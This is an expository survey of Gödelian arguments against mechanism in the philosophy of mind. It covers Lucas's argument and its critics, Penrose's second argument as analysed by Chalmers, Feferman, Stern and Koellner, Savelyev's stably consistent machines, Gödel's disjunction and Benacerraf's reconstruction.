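Gottlob Frege published the first volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* in 1893, meaning to derive arithmetic from axioms that seemed to be plain truths of logic. In June 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms lead to a contradiction, which arises from the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. An inconsistent system proves everything, so Frege's system proves its own Gödel sentence. That sentence is true only if the system cannot prove it, so it is false. Anyone who had applied Lucas's reasoning to Frege's system before Russell's letter would have wrongly claimed to see that its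 Gödel sentence was true.

When W. V. Quine published *Mathematical Logic* in 1940, logicians had been on guard against such paradoxes for almost forty years. Within two years Barkley Rosser, who had strengthened Gödel's first theorem, derived a contradiction from the book's axioms. Hao Wang later found a repair, which Quine adopted. Lucas mentions the episode in his reply to Benacerraf, but misremembers it as Wang's discovery of a contradiction in New Foundations, a different system that Quine proposed in 1937.

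New Foundations illustrates the opposite difficulty, that a system may be consistent without anyone knowing it. In 2020 Krajewski could still cite its consistency as an open question. Following Gödel's proof, or "standing outside" the system, as Lucas put it, did not settle it. Randall Holmes spent years on a proof that the system is consistent, and Sky Wilshaw did not finish checking a version of it in the proof assistant Lean until 2024. If the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence has been true since 1937, but for most of that time no one could establish that.

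None of this casts doubt on the consistency of systems such as Peano arithmetic, for which we have excellent evidence. Lucas's argument succeeds against a machine that proves only the theorems of Peano arithmetic, because we know something the machine cannot prove. But no mechanist thinks such a machine equals a mind. The relevant machine would include every method of proof that an idealised mathematician could ever come to accept, and we have no comparable evidence that it would be consistent.

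### The mechanist's word

Lucas's main reply was that the mechanist should supply the missing premise. He described the debate as a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then responds with something the machine cannot do. The mechanist's claim implies that the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine could not equal the mind. Lucas can therefore ask, "So you say T is consistent?", where T is the machine's system, and the mechanist must either agree or withdraw. In 1990 Lucas compared this to two university examinations. The mechanist conducts the preliminary, which inconsistent machines fail, and every machine that passes then fails the final because it cannot assert its Gödel sentence.

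Suppose that the mechanist does vouch for F's consistency. Lucas can then trust this assurance and conclude that G is true, but a machine that accepted it as a new axiom would reach the same conclusion. Lucas would correctly object that this is a different machine from F, but the mechanist's claim was about Lucas before he received the assurance. If F matched him at that point, his ability to do more with the assurance than F can without it does not distinguish him from a machine.

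The mechanist does not have to give the assurance either. They might say, "I think this machine is equal to you and that you are consistent, but I can't prove either." This position is modest but coherent, and it may be true.

Lucas also tried to make the argument without a mechanist opponent. If I assume that I am the machine and that it is consistent, I can work out under that assumption that G is true, so I cannot also maintain that I am unable to see it. Lucas granted that someone else could say, "F is consistent, but Lucas cannot see that G is true", but he argued that he could not say this about himself.

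This is correct, but it doesn't show that mechanism is false. G. E. Moore noticed that "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd for anyone to assert, although it is often true of people. Similarly, Lucas might be a consistent machine that does not know it is consistent, even though he could never sensibly say so. Also, his reasoning under the hypothesis shows only that G is true if the hypothesis is. F can also prove that G is true if F is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent F cannot prove G without assuming its own consistency, and Lucas has not shown that he can establish G without that assumption either.

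Lucas had another way to get the mechanist to concede that the machine is consistent. He would ask whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence, G. If it can, the machine is inconsistent. If it cannot, there is a sentence it cannot prove, so it must be consistent, and G is true. Lucas thought that a mechanist who did not know the answer had not done the necessary work.

But Krajewski observes that the mechanist can correctly answer "no" only if he knows that the machine is consistent, so the question is no easier than the one it replaces. Lucas would be in difficulty if asked the same question about himself. A machine could also draw the conclusion from the answer, since that step is purely mechanical.

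### Slips and hidden contradictions

The mechanist's other option is to deny step 2 and say that we are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent machine can produce every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem does not show that it is inferior to us. Putnam suggested this to Lucas in conversation, and people do contradict themselves.

Lucas replied that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunctions of a machine rather than its normal operation. When we notice a contradiction, we withdraw one half of it. If we were inconsistent machines, we would accept both halves and be prepared to assert anything.

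The first part of this fairly describes how people behave. But an inconsistent system proves everything only in the sense that a proof of each sentence exists. Someone using the system may never find the contradiction, and will then be as selective as anyone else. Frege's system was inconsistent, but he did not assert that 0 = 1. Krajewski compares a hidden inconsistency to a bug in a large program that works well in all its ordinary uses.

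Lucas considered whether a machine might contain a contradiction but have a rule to keep it from spreading, such as rejecting the longer proof whenever it had proved both a sentence and its negation. He objected that such a machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another merely because the result was inconvenient, which he called "special pleading". This is a good reason not to admire the machine's reasoning, but a weaker reason to think that humans never reason that way. After the paradoxes of set theory were discovered, most mathematicians carried on with their ordinary work long before anyone had agreed on how to repair the theory.

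In his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas conceded that our inconsistency "cannot be ruled out by formal arguments". He said that a rational agent's output is a series of formal systems, each replacing one that turned out to be faulty, and that the principle generating the series "cannot itself be formalised". Such a principle would distinguish us from machines, but Lucas derived this claim from the Gödelian argument, so he cannot use it to support that argument. A machine could also revise its axioms whenever it found a contradiction, as Rogers's machine does.

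Lucas's last defence was that it is reasonable to believe in our own consistency even without proof. He called this belief partly a decision, because we resolve to root out contradictions, and partly an act of faith without which we could not think. But resolving to remove contradictions does not guarantee that none remain, and an assumption we cannot think without may still be false. Anthony Hutton argued that because there is some chance we are inconsistent, claiming consistency amounts to claiming infallibility. Lucas answered that one can know something while admitting that one might conceivably be wrong.

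He was right about knowledge in general. But by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent machine can produce as true the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. If Lucas is a machine and is willing to assert that sentence because he has faith in himself, he is inconsistent. Lucas replied, correctly, that this doesn't apply to a mind that is not a machine, but whether his mind is a machine is the question at issue. In practice, he would have to know which machine he was before he could write the sentence down, and Benacerraf based his own conclusion on that requirement.

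Krajewski, who rejects Lucas's argument, agrees with him that we are probably not hopelessly inconsistent. Lucas's critics disagreed about where he had gone wrong. Some assumed that we are consistent machines that do not know it, and others that we are inconsistent machines. Lucas took some comfort from this disagreement, but his critics do not have to agree, because whether or not we are consistent, his argument does not show that we are not machines.

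### Whiteley's sentence

C. Whiteley replied to Lucas in *Philosophy* the following year. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) he did not defend mechanism, but he doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. He is best known for a sentence that seems to do to Lucas what Lucas does to machines:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he says that he cannot consistently do what he is doing. If he keeps quiet to stay consistent, the sentence seems to be true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. Human beings therefore appear to have the same kind of blind spot as machines.

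The parallel is not exact. A Gödel sentence is a statement about whole numbers, and "provable in F" has a precise definition. Whiteley's sentence uses "consistently assert", which has no such definition, and it refers to itself directly, as the liar paradox does. Gödel designed his construction to avoid both problems. Lucas could also point out that he claims only that minds and machines are different, not that minds are superior. If Whiteley can assert the sentence and Lucas can't, it follows only that they are different people.

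Still, the example weakens the impression that recognising a machine's Gödel sentence as true takes a special power. Whiteley can assert his sentence because it isn't about him. Krajewski imagines a robot called Luke, which evolved over many generations of machines and whose mathematical abilities happen to match Lucas's exactly. Luke and Lucas could each say that if the other is consistent, then the other's Gödel sentence is true. But neither could establish that the other is consistent, so neither could conclude that the other's sentence is true.

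### Lewis and the regress

A mechanist who loses one round of Lucas's game can add the missing Gödel sentence to the machine as an axiom, but the new machine has a new Gödel sentence, and so on. Turing wrote in 1950 that a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas agreed, but did not think his argument required beating them all at once. Each machine may miss some truth although no single truth defeats every machine, just as every number has a greater one although no number is greater than all of them.

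In 1969, David Lewis introduced "Lucas arithmetic", which consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the further truths that the Gödelian procedure supplies. He accepted that it is true and that no Turing machine can produce exactly its theorems, so Lucas would not be a machine if he could produce all of it. But Lewis saw no reason to believe that Lucas could tell, in general, whether a given sentence is a theorem of Lucas arithmetic.

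Lucas answered that he needed only "a small, relevant part" of Lucas arithmetic, the sentence that defeats the particular machine he is given. This is correct for a single machine, but to defeat any machine the mechanist may choose, he must be able to recognise the relevant sentence wherever it lies in Lucas arithmetic. That is very close to the general ability that Lewis said Lucas had not shown.

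Adding the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic (F₀) to its axioms gives a new system, F₁. Adding the Gödel sentence of F₁ gives F₂, and so on. A program can perform all of these steps. Lucas called such a device a "Gödelizing operator", and a machine equipped with one can prove everything provable in F₀, F₁, F₂ and the rest. The combined system is called F_ω, where ω is the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. Ordinals number the positions in a sequence, including positions that come after infinitely many others. A program can list the axioms of F_ω, so F_ω also has a Gödel sentence. Adding that sentence gives F_ω+1, and the regress continues to ω + 2, ω + ω and beyond.

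To continue, someone has to specify the later ordinals with programs. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no single program can name all the ordinals that programs can describe. Douglas Hofstadter argued that a human being would therefore also eventually run out of ways to continue. Lucas replied that this assumes people have the same limits as machines. He added that the mechanist, rather than the mind, has the difficult job of naming huge ordinals, and that the mind only has to take one further step, which is always easy.

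Writing down the next Gödel sentence is easy, but knowing that it is true is harder, because this requires knowing that the mechanist's latest system is consistent. Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 showed how much this can involve. With a free choice of names for the ordinals, systems built up in this way eventually prove every true statement that no number has a given checkable property. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, is one such statement. But the result depends on the choice of names. One can design a program that names an ordinal only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and anyone who recognises that it names an ordinal has in effect already settled the conjecture. Turing said that this recognition requires intuition. Lucas took this as support, since it suggests an ability that goes beyond any mechanical method, but nobody has shown that people have such an ability without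 limit.

The regress can fail at the first step. Adding to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent gives a consistent system, F′, that proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence. Adding that Gödel sentence to F′ would therefore make it inconsistent. To avoid this, the mechanist's starting system must satisfy a stronger condition than consistency. Stewart Shapiro studied these sequences in detail and concluded that they support neither side of the debate about mechanism.

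### Krajewski's dilemma

The objections to step 4 concern what Lucas knows about a given machine. Krajewski's result, which builds on earlier work by Wang and by G. Lee Bowie, concerns step 6, where Lucas claims to have a reply to every machine.

Let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be a list of all the machines that produce statements of arithmetic. Suppose Lucas has a rule that, given a machine's number n, returns a sentence r(n) as his reply. Krajewski places very few requirements on this rule.

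- A program can carry it out.
- It gives a reply to every consistent machine, and perhaps to some others.
- If Mₙ is consistent, r(n) is a sentence that Mₙ does not produce.

The replies need not be Gödel sentences or even be true, but Krajewski proves that the set A of all the replies is inconsistent.

1. A program can carry out the rule, so a program can also list A. Some machine on the list, Mₖ, therefore produces exactly the sentences in A.
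2. Suppose that A is consistent. Then Mₖ is a consistent machine, and the rule gives it a reply, r(k).
3. Mₖ does not produce r(k), because the rule gives each consistent machine a sentence that the machine does not produce.
4. But r(k) is one of the replies, so it is in A, and Mₖ does produce it.

This is a contradiction, so A is inconsistent. Anyone prepared to stand by every reply the rule gives is committed to an inconsistent set of statements.

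When the replies are Gödel sentences, a single reply to an inconsistent machine is enough to make Lucas contradict elementary arithmetic, and the rule will sometimes produce such a reply. An inconsistent machine proves its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Because a program can check the machine's proof, elementary arithmetic can verify that the proof exists and so refute the sentence.

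Lucas cannot solve this problem with a rule for replying only to consistent machines, because the rule would require a program that lists all the consistent machines and no others, and no such program exists. If one did, another program could list the Gödel sentences of all these machines. Those sentences are all true, so adding them to basic arithmetic would give a consistent system. A machine that proved the theorems of this system would itself be consistent, so its Gödel sentence would be on the list. The machine would then prove its own Gödel sentence, which a consistent machine cannot do.

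So if Lucas's rule is mechanical, it makes him inconsistent, and if he limits it to consistent machines, he needs a test for consistency that no machine has. He may have such a test, but having it would already put him beyond any machine, which is what he was supposed to prove. Getting the mechanist to certify the machines doesn't help, because the mechanist would then need the same power. Lucas protested that the lack of a procedure that always tells us whether a system is consistent means that "we cannot always tell, not that we can never tell". That is true, but it only allows him to defeat some machines, and step 6 requires him to defeat them all.

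Judson Webb had put a related dilemma to Lucas in 1980. If Lucas's method is exact enough for us to be sure it works, then by the Church-Turing thesis a machine can carry it out too. Lucas answered that he was not relying on a fixed method. Each refutation of a particular machine is exact, but the refutations share a style of argument that an intelligent person can learn without being able to write it down as a program. He compared himself to someone arguing with a finitist, who accepts a statement about numbers for 0 and accepts the step from each number to the next, but refuses to generalise to all numbers. The generalisation is reasonable even though the finitist can verify only one case at a time.

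The comparison fails because some instances in Lucas's case are false, whereas in the finitist's case all are true and the only question is whether we may generalise. The Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine is false, and no mechanical method picks out all and only the true Gödel sentences. If people can pick them out by an informal skill, Lucas is right about the mind. His evidence for this skill is that it works on machines we already have good reason to think are consistent, but a mechanist would also expect it to work on those machines.

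## Penrose's second argument

Roger Penrose, like Lucas, attacked mechanism as a thesis about the mathematical output of an idealised mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) resembles Lucas's and faces many of the same objections. Penrose, however, used Turing's theorem about halting programs, which he restated in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

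Suppose that a single program A captures all our methods for showing that a computation never ends. Given a program and an input, A halts only if the program runs forever on that input, so A's halting proves that the computation never ends. A diagonal argument like the one that settles the halting problem shows that some program runs forever on its own number, although A never halts when given that program and number. So we know that this computation never ends, but A cannot establish it.

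But we know it only if we know that A never issues a wrong certificate. Penrose acknowledged this in 1994, when he concluded only that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Chalmers (1995) accepts that conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. A mechanist can accept it too, simply by adding that our algorithm is sound but we cannot know that it is.

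Penrose first tried to exclude this possibility by arguing that we could recognise the soundness of any system that captured our reasoning. He thought we would see that its axioms were true, and would hardly rely on rules of inference we found dubious. Chalmers replied that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

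Later in the same chapter, Penrose gave a different argument, which he summarised in an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician. Nine people reviewed the book for the journal *Psyche*, and only Chalmers discussed this argument in detail.

### The argument

"I am F" means that the formal system F proves exactly what I could in principle prove. F′ now stands for F with "I am F" added as an axiom. A mathematician presented with F could reason as follows.

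1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Everything I can prove is true, so everything F proves is true.
3. F′ adds to F only the statement "I am F", which is true by supposition. So everything F′ proves is true as well.
4. F′ is therefore consistent. By Gödel's first theorem, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F′), and G(F′) is true.
5. In steps 1 to 4, I have proved "if I am F, then G(F′)".
6. F proves everything I can prove, so F proves "if I am F, then G(F′)".
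7. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

Nothing in the reasoning depends on which system F is, so the mathematician can repeat it for any other.

Lucas had to know that the machine he was given was consistent, which he could learn only by examining it or taking the mechanist's word. Penrose's mathematician never examines F. She trusts her own methods of proof, so if F captured those methods, she would trust F too. If F doesn't capture them, she isn't F, and she doesn't need to know whether F is consistent.

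In steps 5 to 7, the supposition "I am F" leads to a proof of the Gödel sentence of the larger system F′, not just that of the smaller system F. The mathematician proves a conditional about F′, and the supposition implies that F proves the same conditional. The extra axiom then lets F′ derive the conditional's conclusion, which is its own Gödel sentence.

Chalmers stated the argument with a stronger supposition, that I know I am F. The conclusion is then only that I could not know I am F, even by studying my own brain. Penrose (1996), replying to the reviewers, pointed out that it is enough to suppose that I am F, because the mathematician can work out what would follow if she were F without taking a view on whether she is. The seven steps above follow Penrose's version. If they succeed, they show that she is not any system that someone could present to her.

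### Certainty about one's own soundness

Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's, but he felt that it reached its conclusion as if by magic, and he wondered why F could not go through the same reasoning. A machine could print the seven steps and would then have "proved" that it was not a machine. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent machine cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine that accepted step 2 as a theorem would be inconsistent. Penrose could welcome this result if humans could accept that everything they prove is true without becoming inconsistent, but Chalmers argued that they cannot.

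Step 2 uses the premise that everything I can prove is true. Step 5 counts reasoning that relies on this premise as a proof, so it treats the premise itself as something I can prove. The argument therefore requires me to be certain of my own soundness in the same way that I am certain of a theorem.

Following a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, another reviewer, Chalmers considered a reasoner that knows ordinary arithmetic and can make statements about its own beliefs. Let B(A) mean that the reasoner believes A "unassailably", Penrose's word for the kind of certainty a proof gives. Chalmers assumed three things.

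- If the reasoner can assert A, it can assert B(A).
- It can assert that if it believes A and believes A → C, then it believes C.
- It can assert B(A) → B(B(A)).

These are the derivability conditions D1 to D3, with belief in place of provability. The proof of Löb's theorem uses only those conditions, the diagonal lemma and ordinary logic. It requires the reasoner's sentences to have code numbers, but not a program that lists the sentences the reasoner believes. Löb's theorem therefore holds for this reasoner whether or not it is a machine. If the reasoner can assert "if I believe P, then P", it can assert P. A reasoner certain of its own soundness can assert that conditional for every P, so it can assert every sentence, including 0 = 1.

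Being certain of its own consistency is enough to lead the reasoner into contradiction, since "I do not believe 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Chalmers derived the contradiction directly from a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can work out that if it believed G, it would also believe that it believed G, and would therefore believe a contradiction. It is certain that it believes no contradictions, so it concludes that it does not believe G. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so it asserts G. By the first condition, it can then assert that it believes G, which contradicts its earlier conclusion.

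This derivation does not use the supposition that the reasoner is a formal system. Penrose reached a contradiction and blamed it on "I am F", but his other premises contradict each other without it. Contradictory premises refute any supposition added to them, including "I am not F".

Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot be unassailably certain of it. One could instead give up one of the three conditions, but he found them harder to doubt, and Penrose himself relies on similar assumptions. A mathematician can still be very confident that her methods are sound, as she can be that a well-tested bridge will hold, but Penrose's argument needs more than this. If she only has good reason to think she is sound, steps 1 to 4 give her good reason to believe the conditional in step 5 but do not prove it. Since F matches what she can prove, it need not contain the conditional, and step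 6 fails.

### Feferman's corrections

The logician Solomon Feferman, another reviewer, found several technical errors in the book. Penrose had built his argument around the statement that F is ω-consistent, the extra condition in Gödel's original proof, and had said that this statement had the same simple form as a Gödel sentence. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman pointed out that its form is more complicated. He also noted that Penrose credited Rosser with a result that is really Gödel's second theorem, and that Penrose wrongly claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. A counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

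Penrose accepted the corrections and replaced the statement of ω-consistency with the Gödel sentence in later printings. Feferman himself did not think the errors undermined the argument. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's reasoning did not strengthen his conviction. He also disputed Penrose's view that we come to accept a Gödel sentence by understanding what the axioms of F are about and seeing that they are true. He answered that a logician can sometimes establish the consistency of F by reducing it to the consistency of another system that we have better reasons to accept, without deciding whether the objects F describes exist.

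His most important correction for the later debate concerned the word "sound", which Penrose had used in two senses. It could mean that everything F proves about arithmetic is true, or only that every P-sentence F proves is true. A P-sentence, in Penrose's terminology, states that a particular computation never halts. Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to a P-sentence, because a program could search for a counterexample. Consistency statements and Gödel sentences are also equivalent to P-sentences.

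For P-sentences, soundness is the same as consistency, as David Hilbert had observed. Suppose F proves that a computation never halts, but the computation does halt. F contains enough arithmetic to check each step, so it also proves that the computation halts, which makes F inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore never proves a false P-sentence, although it may prove more complicated sentences that are false.

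### Penrose's restriction to P-sentences

Penrose used the narrower sense of soundness to answer Chalmers. He found it hard to accept that mathematicians could not consistently trust their own methods, since the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. He agreed that a reasoner who applies this trust to sentences of every kind will fall into paradox, and compared the mistake to reasoning about the set of all sets. He therefore limited the sentences the reasoner may assert.

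Penrose described an imaginary reasoner that asserts a P-sentence if and only if it is true, and asserts nothing else except that some P-sentences are false. It is not a machine, because no machine could do this. It may privately think about anything, including the fact that all its assertions are true. Chalmers's derivation doesn't apply to it, because "I do not believe G" is not a P-sentence and the reasoner never has to assert or deny it. Penrose said that he had imposed the same restriction on the robots' assertions in his book.

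The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself if it keeps that trust out of its official assertions, but the seven-step argument requires the trust to be one of those assertions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, checked the argument line by line and found that two of its inferences fail if the principles about what I can prove apply only to sentences of arithmetic. P-sentences are sentences of arithmetic, so the same inferences fail if the principles apply only to P-sentences.

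The argument first fails at step 3. Whatever F′ proves follows from F together with "I am F". To show that F′ proves only truths, one must know that the conditionals F proves beginning "if I am F" are true. But "I am F" is about what I can prove, so these conditionals are not sentences of arithmetic, and the restricted premise does not cover them. Step 5 fails for a similar reason, since "if I am F, then G(F′)" is not a sentence of arithmetic either. The restricted principle therefore does not include it among the things I can prove, and there is no reason to expect F to prove it.

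Penrose suggested that one could repeat the argument with a wider class of sentences, and then a wider one still. Stern replies that the same problem would recur at each level.

### Formal versions with a truth predicate

Stern also identified the two principles about provability that the argument needs in unrestricted form. K(A) means that an idealised mind can prove A.

- If K(A), then A.
- Whenever we have established A, we may conclude K(A).

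These principles justify every step of Penrose's reasoning. However, John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 had shown that the principles contradict each other in any theory with basic arithmetic. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence D is equivalent to "not K(D)". If K(D) held, D would be true by the first principle, and so K(D) would be false. Therefore K(D) is false. But this proves D, so K(D) holds by the second principle. This derivation is shorter than Chalmers's and needs only the first of his three conditions, but it assumes full soundness where he assumed only consistency.

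Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, reached much the same conclusion. He argued that Penrose seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability, and that these notions make Penrose's premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting them either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström, who wrote about the argument in 2001 and 2006, also found it inconclusive.

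This leaves open whether a better theory of truth and provability could rescue the argument. Gödel had hoped for something similar, telling Hao Wang that resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves would give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. The logician Peter Koellner tested this idea by formalising Penrose's argument with predicates for both truth and provability. The first principle then becomes "everything an idealised mind can prove is true", and the argument also needs a rule that allows one to infer from A that A is true. Penrose uses this rule in step 3, where he goes from supposing that I am F to treating "I am F" as one more truth.

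An acceptable theory of truth has to restrict the rule to exclude cases like the liar sentence, because applying the rule to that sentence would make both it and its negation true.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, used a system called DTK, in which the notions of truth and provability can apply to sentences that contain them. DTK separates determinate sentences, for which truth behaves as expected, from indeterminate ones such as the liar. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Koellner rejects step 3's inference from "I am F" to its truth, and step 5's claim that an idealised mind can prove the conditional about G(F′). On his analysis, both steps apply a rule to an indeterminate sentence.

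Koellner also proved that no repair within DTK would help, because one can neither prove nor refute in that system that some machine matches the output of an idealised mind. He showed that this still holds with stronger principles about provability, and he gave reasons to think it would hold under any plausible change to the theory of truth. These results concern what follows from general principles about truth and proof, so they don't exclude other kinds of evidence about whether the mind is a machine. But Penrose meant his argument to follow from such principles and Gödel's theorem alone.

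*Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps against Koellner's diagnosis by interpreting the disputed formulas over sentences of arithmetic only, although it still finds the argument partly inconclusive. Stern constructed a consistent theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's general strategy yields an argument against mechanism. He did not endorse the argument, because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory.

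### Reasoners who change their minds

Mathematicians' mistakes also challenge the premise that everything I can prove is true. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Drew McDermott, another reviewer in *Psyche*, used this case to question whether mathematicians resemble a sound system at all. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns the standard they use to do so. McDermott found Penrose's notion of "unassailable" truth too vague to identify that standard.

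One way to make Penrose's answer more precise is to consider only the statements a reasoner never takes back. Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems*, describes machines that can withdraw their assertions. A sentence is stable if the machine asserts it at some point and never withdraws it afterwards. The machine is stably consistent if its stable sentences are consistent with one another, even if it contradicted itself along the way.

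A computer that can withdraw its assertions could begin by asserting that no program ever halts. It then runs all the programs, a few steps at a time, and whenever one halts, it withdraws its assertion about that program and asserts that the program halts. Its stable sentences, the ones it never withdraws, are all true, and together they settle whether each program halts. No Turing machine can list those sentences without ever withdrawing one. So even if human beings eventually settled on a body of truths that no formal system could contain, they could still be machines.

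Savelyev shows that incompleteness still applies to such machines. If all of a machine's stable sentences are true, one can use its program to construct a true sentence that they do not prove. Tarski's theorem already implies that such a sentence exists, but doesn't show how to construct one.

A further version of the result assumes stable 1-consistency in place of truth. A machine violates this condition if it settles on "some number has property p" and also settles, for each number, on the statement that that number lacks p, where p is a property that a program can check. The weaker condition of stable consistency would not be enough, because the self-correcting machine that was a problem for Lucas settles on a consistent set that leaves no question of arithmetic undecided. Peano arithmetic proves that if the machine is stably 1-consistent, the constructed sentence is true. So if a stably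 1-consistent machine has all of Peano arithmetic among its stable sentences, those sentences cannot prove that it is stably 1-consistent. A person who wanted to outdo the machine would have to establish its stable 1-consistency by some other means, just as Lucas had to establish that his opponent's machine was consistent.

Savelyev applies the result to humanity as a whole, taking the consensus of mathematicians over time as its output. He thinks it inconceivable that this output is not stably 1-consistent. Even with that assumption, he obtains only a version of the either-or conclusion that Gödel drew in 1951. Either some of the brain's cognitive processes are not computable, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that humanity will never permanently settle on. A mechanist can accept the second alternative.

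## Can a machine know which machine it is?

Many logicians who reject the arguments of Lucas and Penrose accept the weaker conclusion that if an idealised mind were a machine, there would be something about itself that it could not prove. Gödel stated a version of this in his 1951 lecture, ten years before Lucas's paper. As before, mechanism here is the thesis about an idealised mind's mathematical output.

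### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel distinguished objective mathematics, the collection of all true mathematical statements, from subjective mathematics, the collection of all statements that an idealised mind could prove by any means. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls the first collection T and the second K, and writes F for the theorems of a formal system. Gödel made three claims that can be stated in this notation.

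1. If everything in F is true, F does not contain all of T. F is then consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove the true statement that it is.
2. If an idealised mind can prove that everything in F is true, F does not contain all of K. The mind can go on to prove that F is consistent, which F cannot do.
3. Either no formal system has exactly K as its theorems, or there is a true statement that an idealised mind can neither prove nor refute.

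The last claim is Gödel's disjunction. To see why it holds, suppose that some F has exactly K as its theorems. An idealised mind proves only truths, so every theorem of F is true, and by claim 1 there is some truth that F does not prove. F does not prove the negation of that truth either, because the negation is false. An idealised mind proves only what F proves, so it can prove neither the truth nor its negation. Logicians call such a statement absolutely undecidable. Gödel noted that both halves of the disjunction could be true.

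A statement that one system leaves open need not be absolutely undecidable. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, can. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on up through set theory. If an idealised mind can prove everything that these systems prove, then K goes beyond each of them, but it does not follow that K goes beyond every formal system. Gödel allowed that a finite rule might produce every axiom we would ever find evident. We could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct, and we would mistake our inability to understand ourselves for inexhaustibility.

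He called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", but did not claim to have established either half. He believed the first half was true and the second false, which would mean that no machine equals the mind and that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question. In *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument*, Wrigley (2022) argues that this position presupposes a special ability to recognise recursive ordinals, the ones that programs can describe. Wrigley shows that we have this ability if and only if there are no absolutely undecidable statements of arithmetic. Lucas's regress of Gödel sentences had difficulty with the same kind of recognition.

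Gödel thought that either half of the disjunction would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it cannot be reduced to the workings of a brain with finitely many parts. If there are absolutely undecidable statements, he argued, mathematics cannot be merely our own creation, because creators know all the properties of what they create. The second inference is doubtful, since programmers often cannot tell whether a program they have written will ever halt.

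### Benacerraf's reconstruction

In his 1967 paper, Benacerraf criticised Lucas and then tried to build the best argument he could from Lucas's materials. Let S be everything I can prove, together with all its logical consequences. I can prove only what is true, so S is consistent. I have just proved this, so I can prove that S is consistent. Now suppose that some program W satisfies three conditions.

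- (a) I can prove that W's output includes Robinson arithmetic.
- (b) I can prove that everything W prints is in S.
- (c) W prints everything in S.

A contradiction follows.

1. By (b) and the consistency of S, I can prove that W is consistent.
2. By (a), I can restate this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W), and prove that sentence.
3. By (c), W prints Con(W).
4. By Gödel's second theorem, W is inconsistent.
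5. By (b), everything W prints is in S, so S is inconsistent too. But S is consistent.

No program can therefore satisfy all three conditions. Lucas concluded that (c) is false of every program, which would mean that he can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf pointed out that (a) or (b) might be false instead. W might print exactly what I can prove, even though I cannot prove that I could prove everything it prints. He concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

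For Step 2, I also need the text of the program, because Con(W) refers to it. If someone gave me a sealed box that printed theorems, I would have no general way to work out its program from the output, so I could not write down its Gödel sentence. I may be in the same position with myself, since I can observe what I prove but not the rules that produce it. The help Lucas expected from other mathematicians would be useful only once he had the program, and he would still need to prove (b).

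Benacerraf noticed that the contradiction does not require me to identify W as myself. If someone showed me a duplicate of myself and let me inspect its program, I could not prove both (a) and (b) about the duplicate. One person he explained this to concluded that psychology as we know it was impossible. Benacerraf declined to take sides. The inference seems too quick, because (b) requires a mathematical proof and psychologists work with evidence that falls well short of proof.

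In an appendix, Benacerraf raised a more serious problem. His argument assumed that whatever I can prove is true, and that I can prove whatever I have proved. Myhill had already shown in 1960 that these principles contradict each other, even without any assumption about machines. Benacerraf hoped to keep enough of them to save his conclusion, but left the details for another paper.

### A language for knowledge

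In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt worked with epistemic arithmetic, a formal language in which the contradiction does not arise. It adds a symbol K, meaning "I know that", to the language of Peano arithmetic. Like the word "not", K attaches to a sentence to form another sentence. The diagonal lemma applies to properties of code numbers, and K is not such a property, so the lemma cannot produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence".

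The axioms describe an idealised knower.

- I know every truth of logic.
- If I know A, and I know that A implies B, then I know B.
- If I know A, then A is true.
- If I know A, then I know that I know A.

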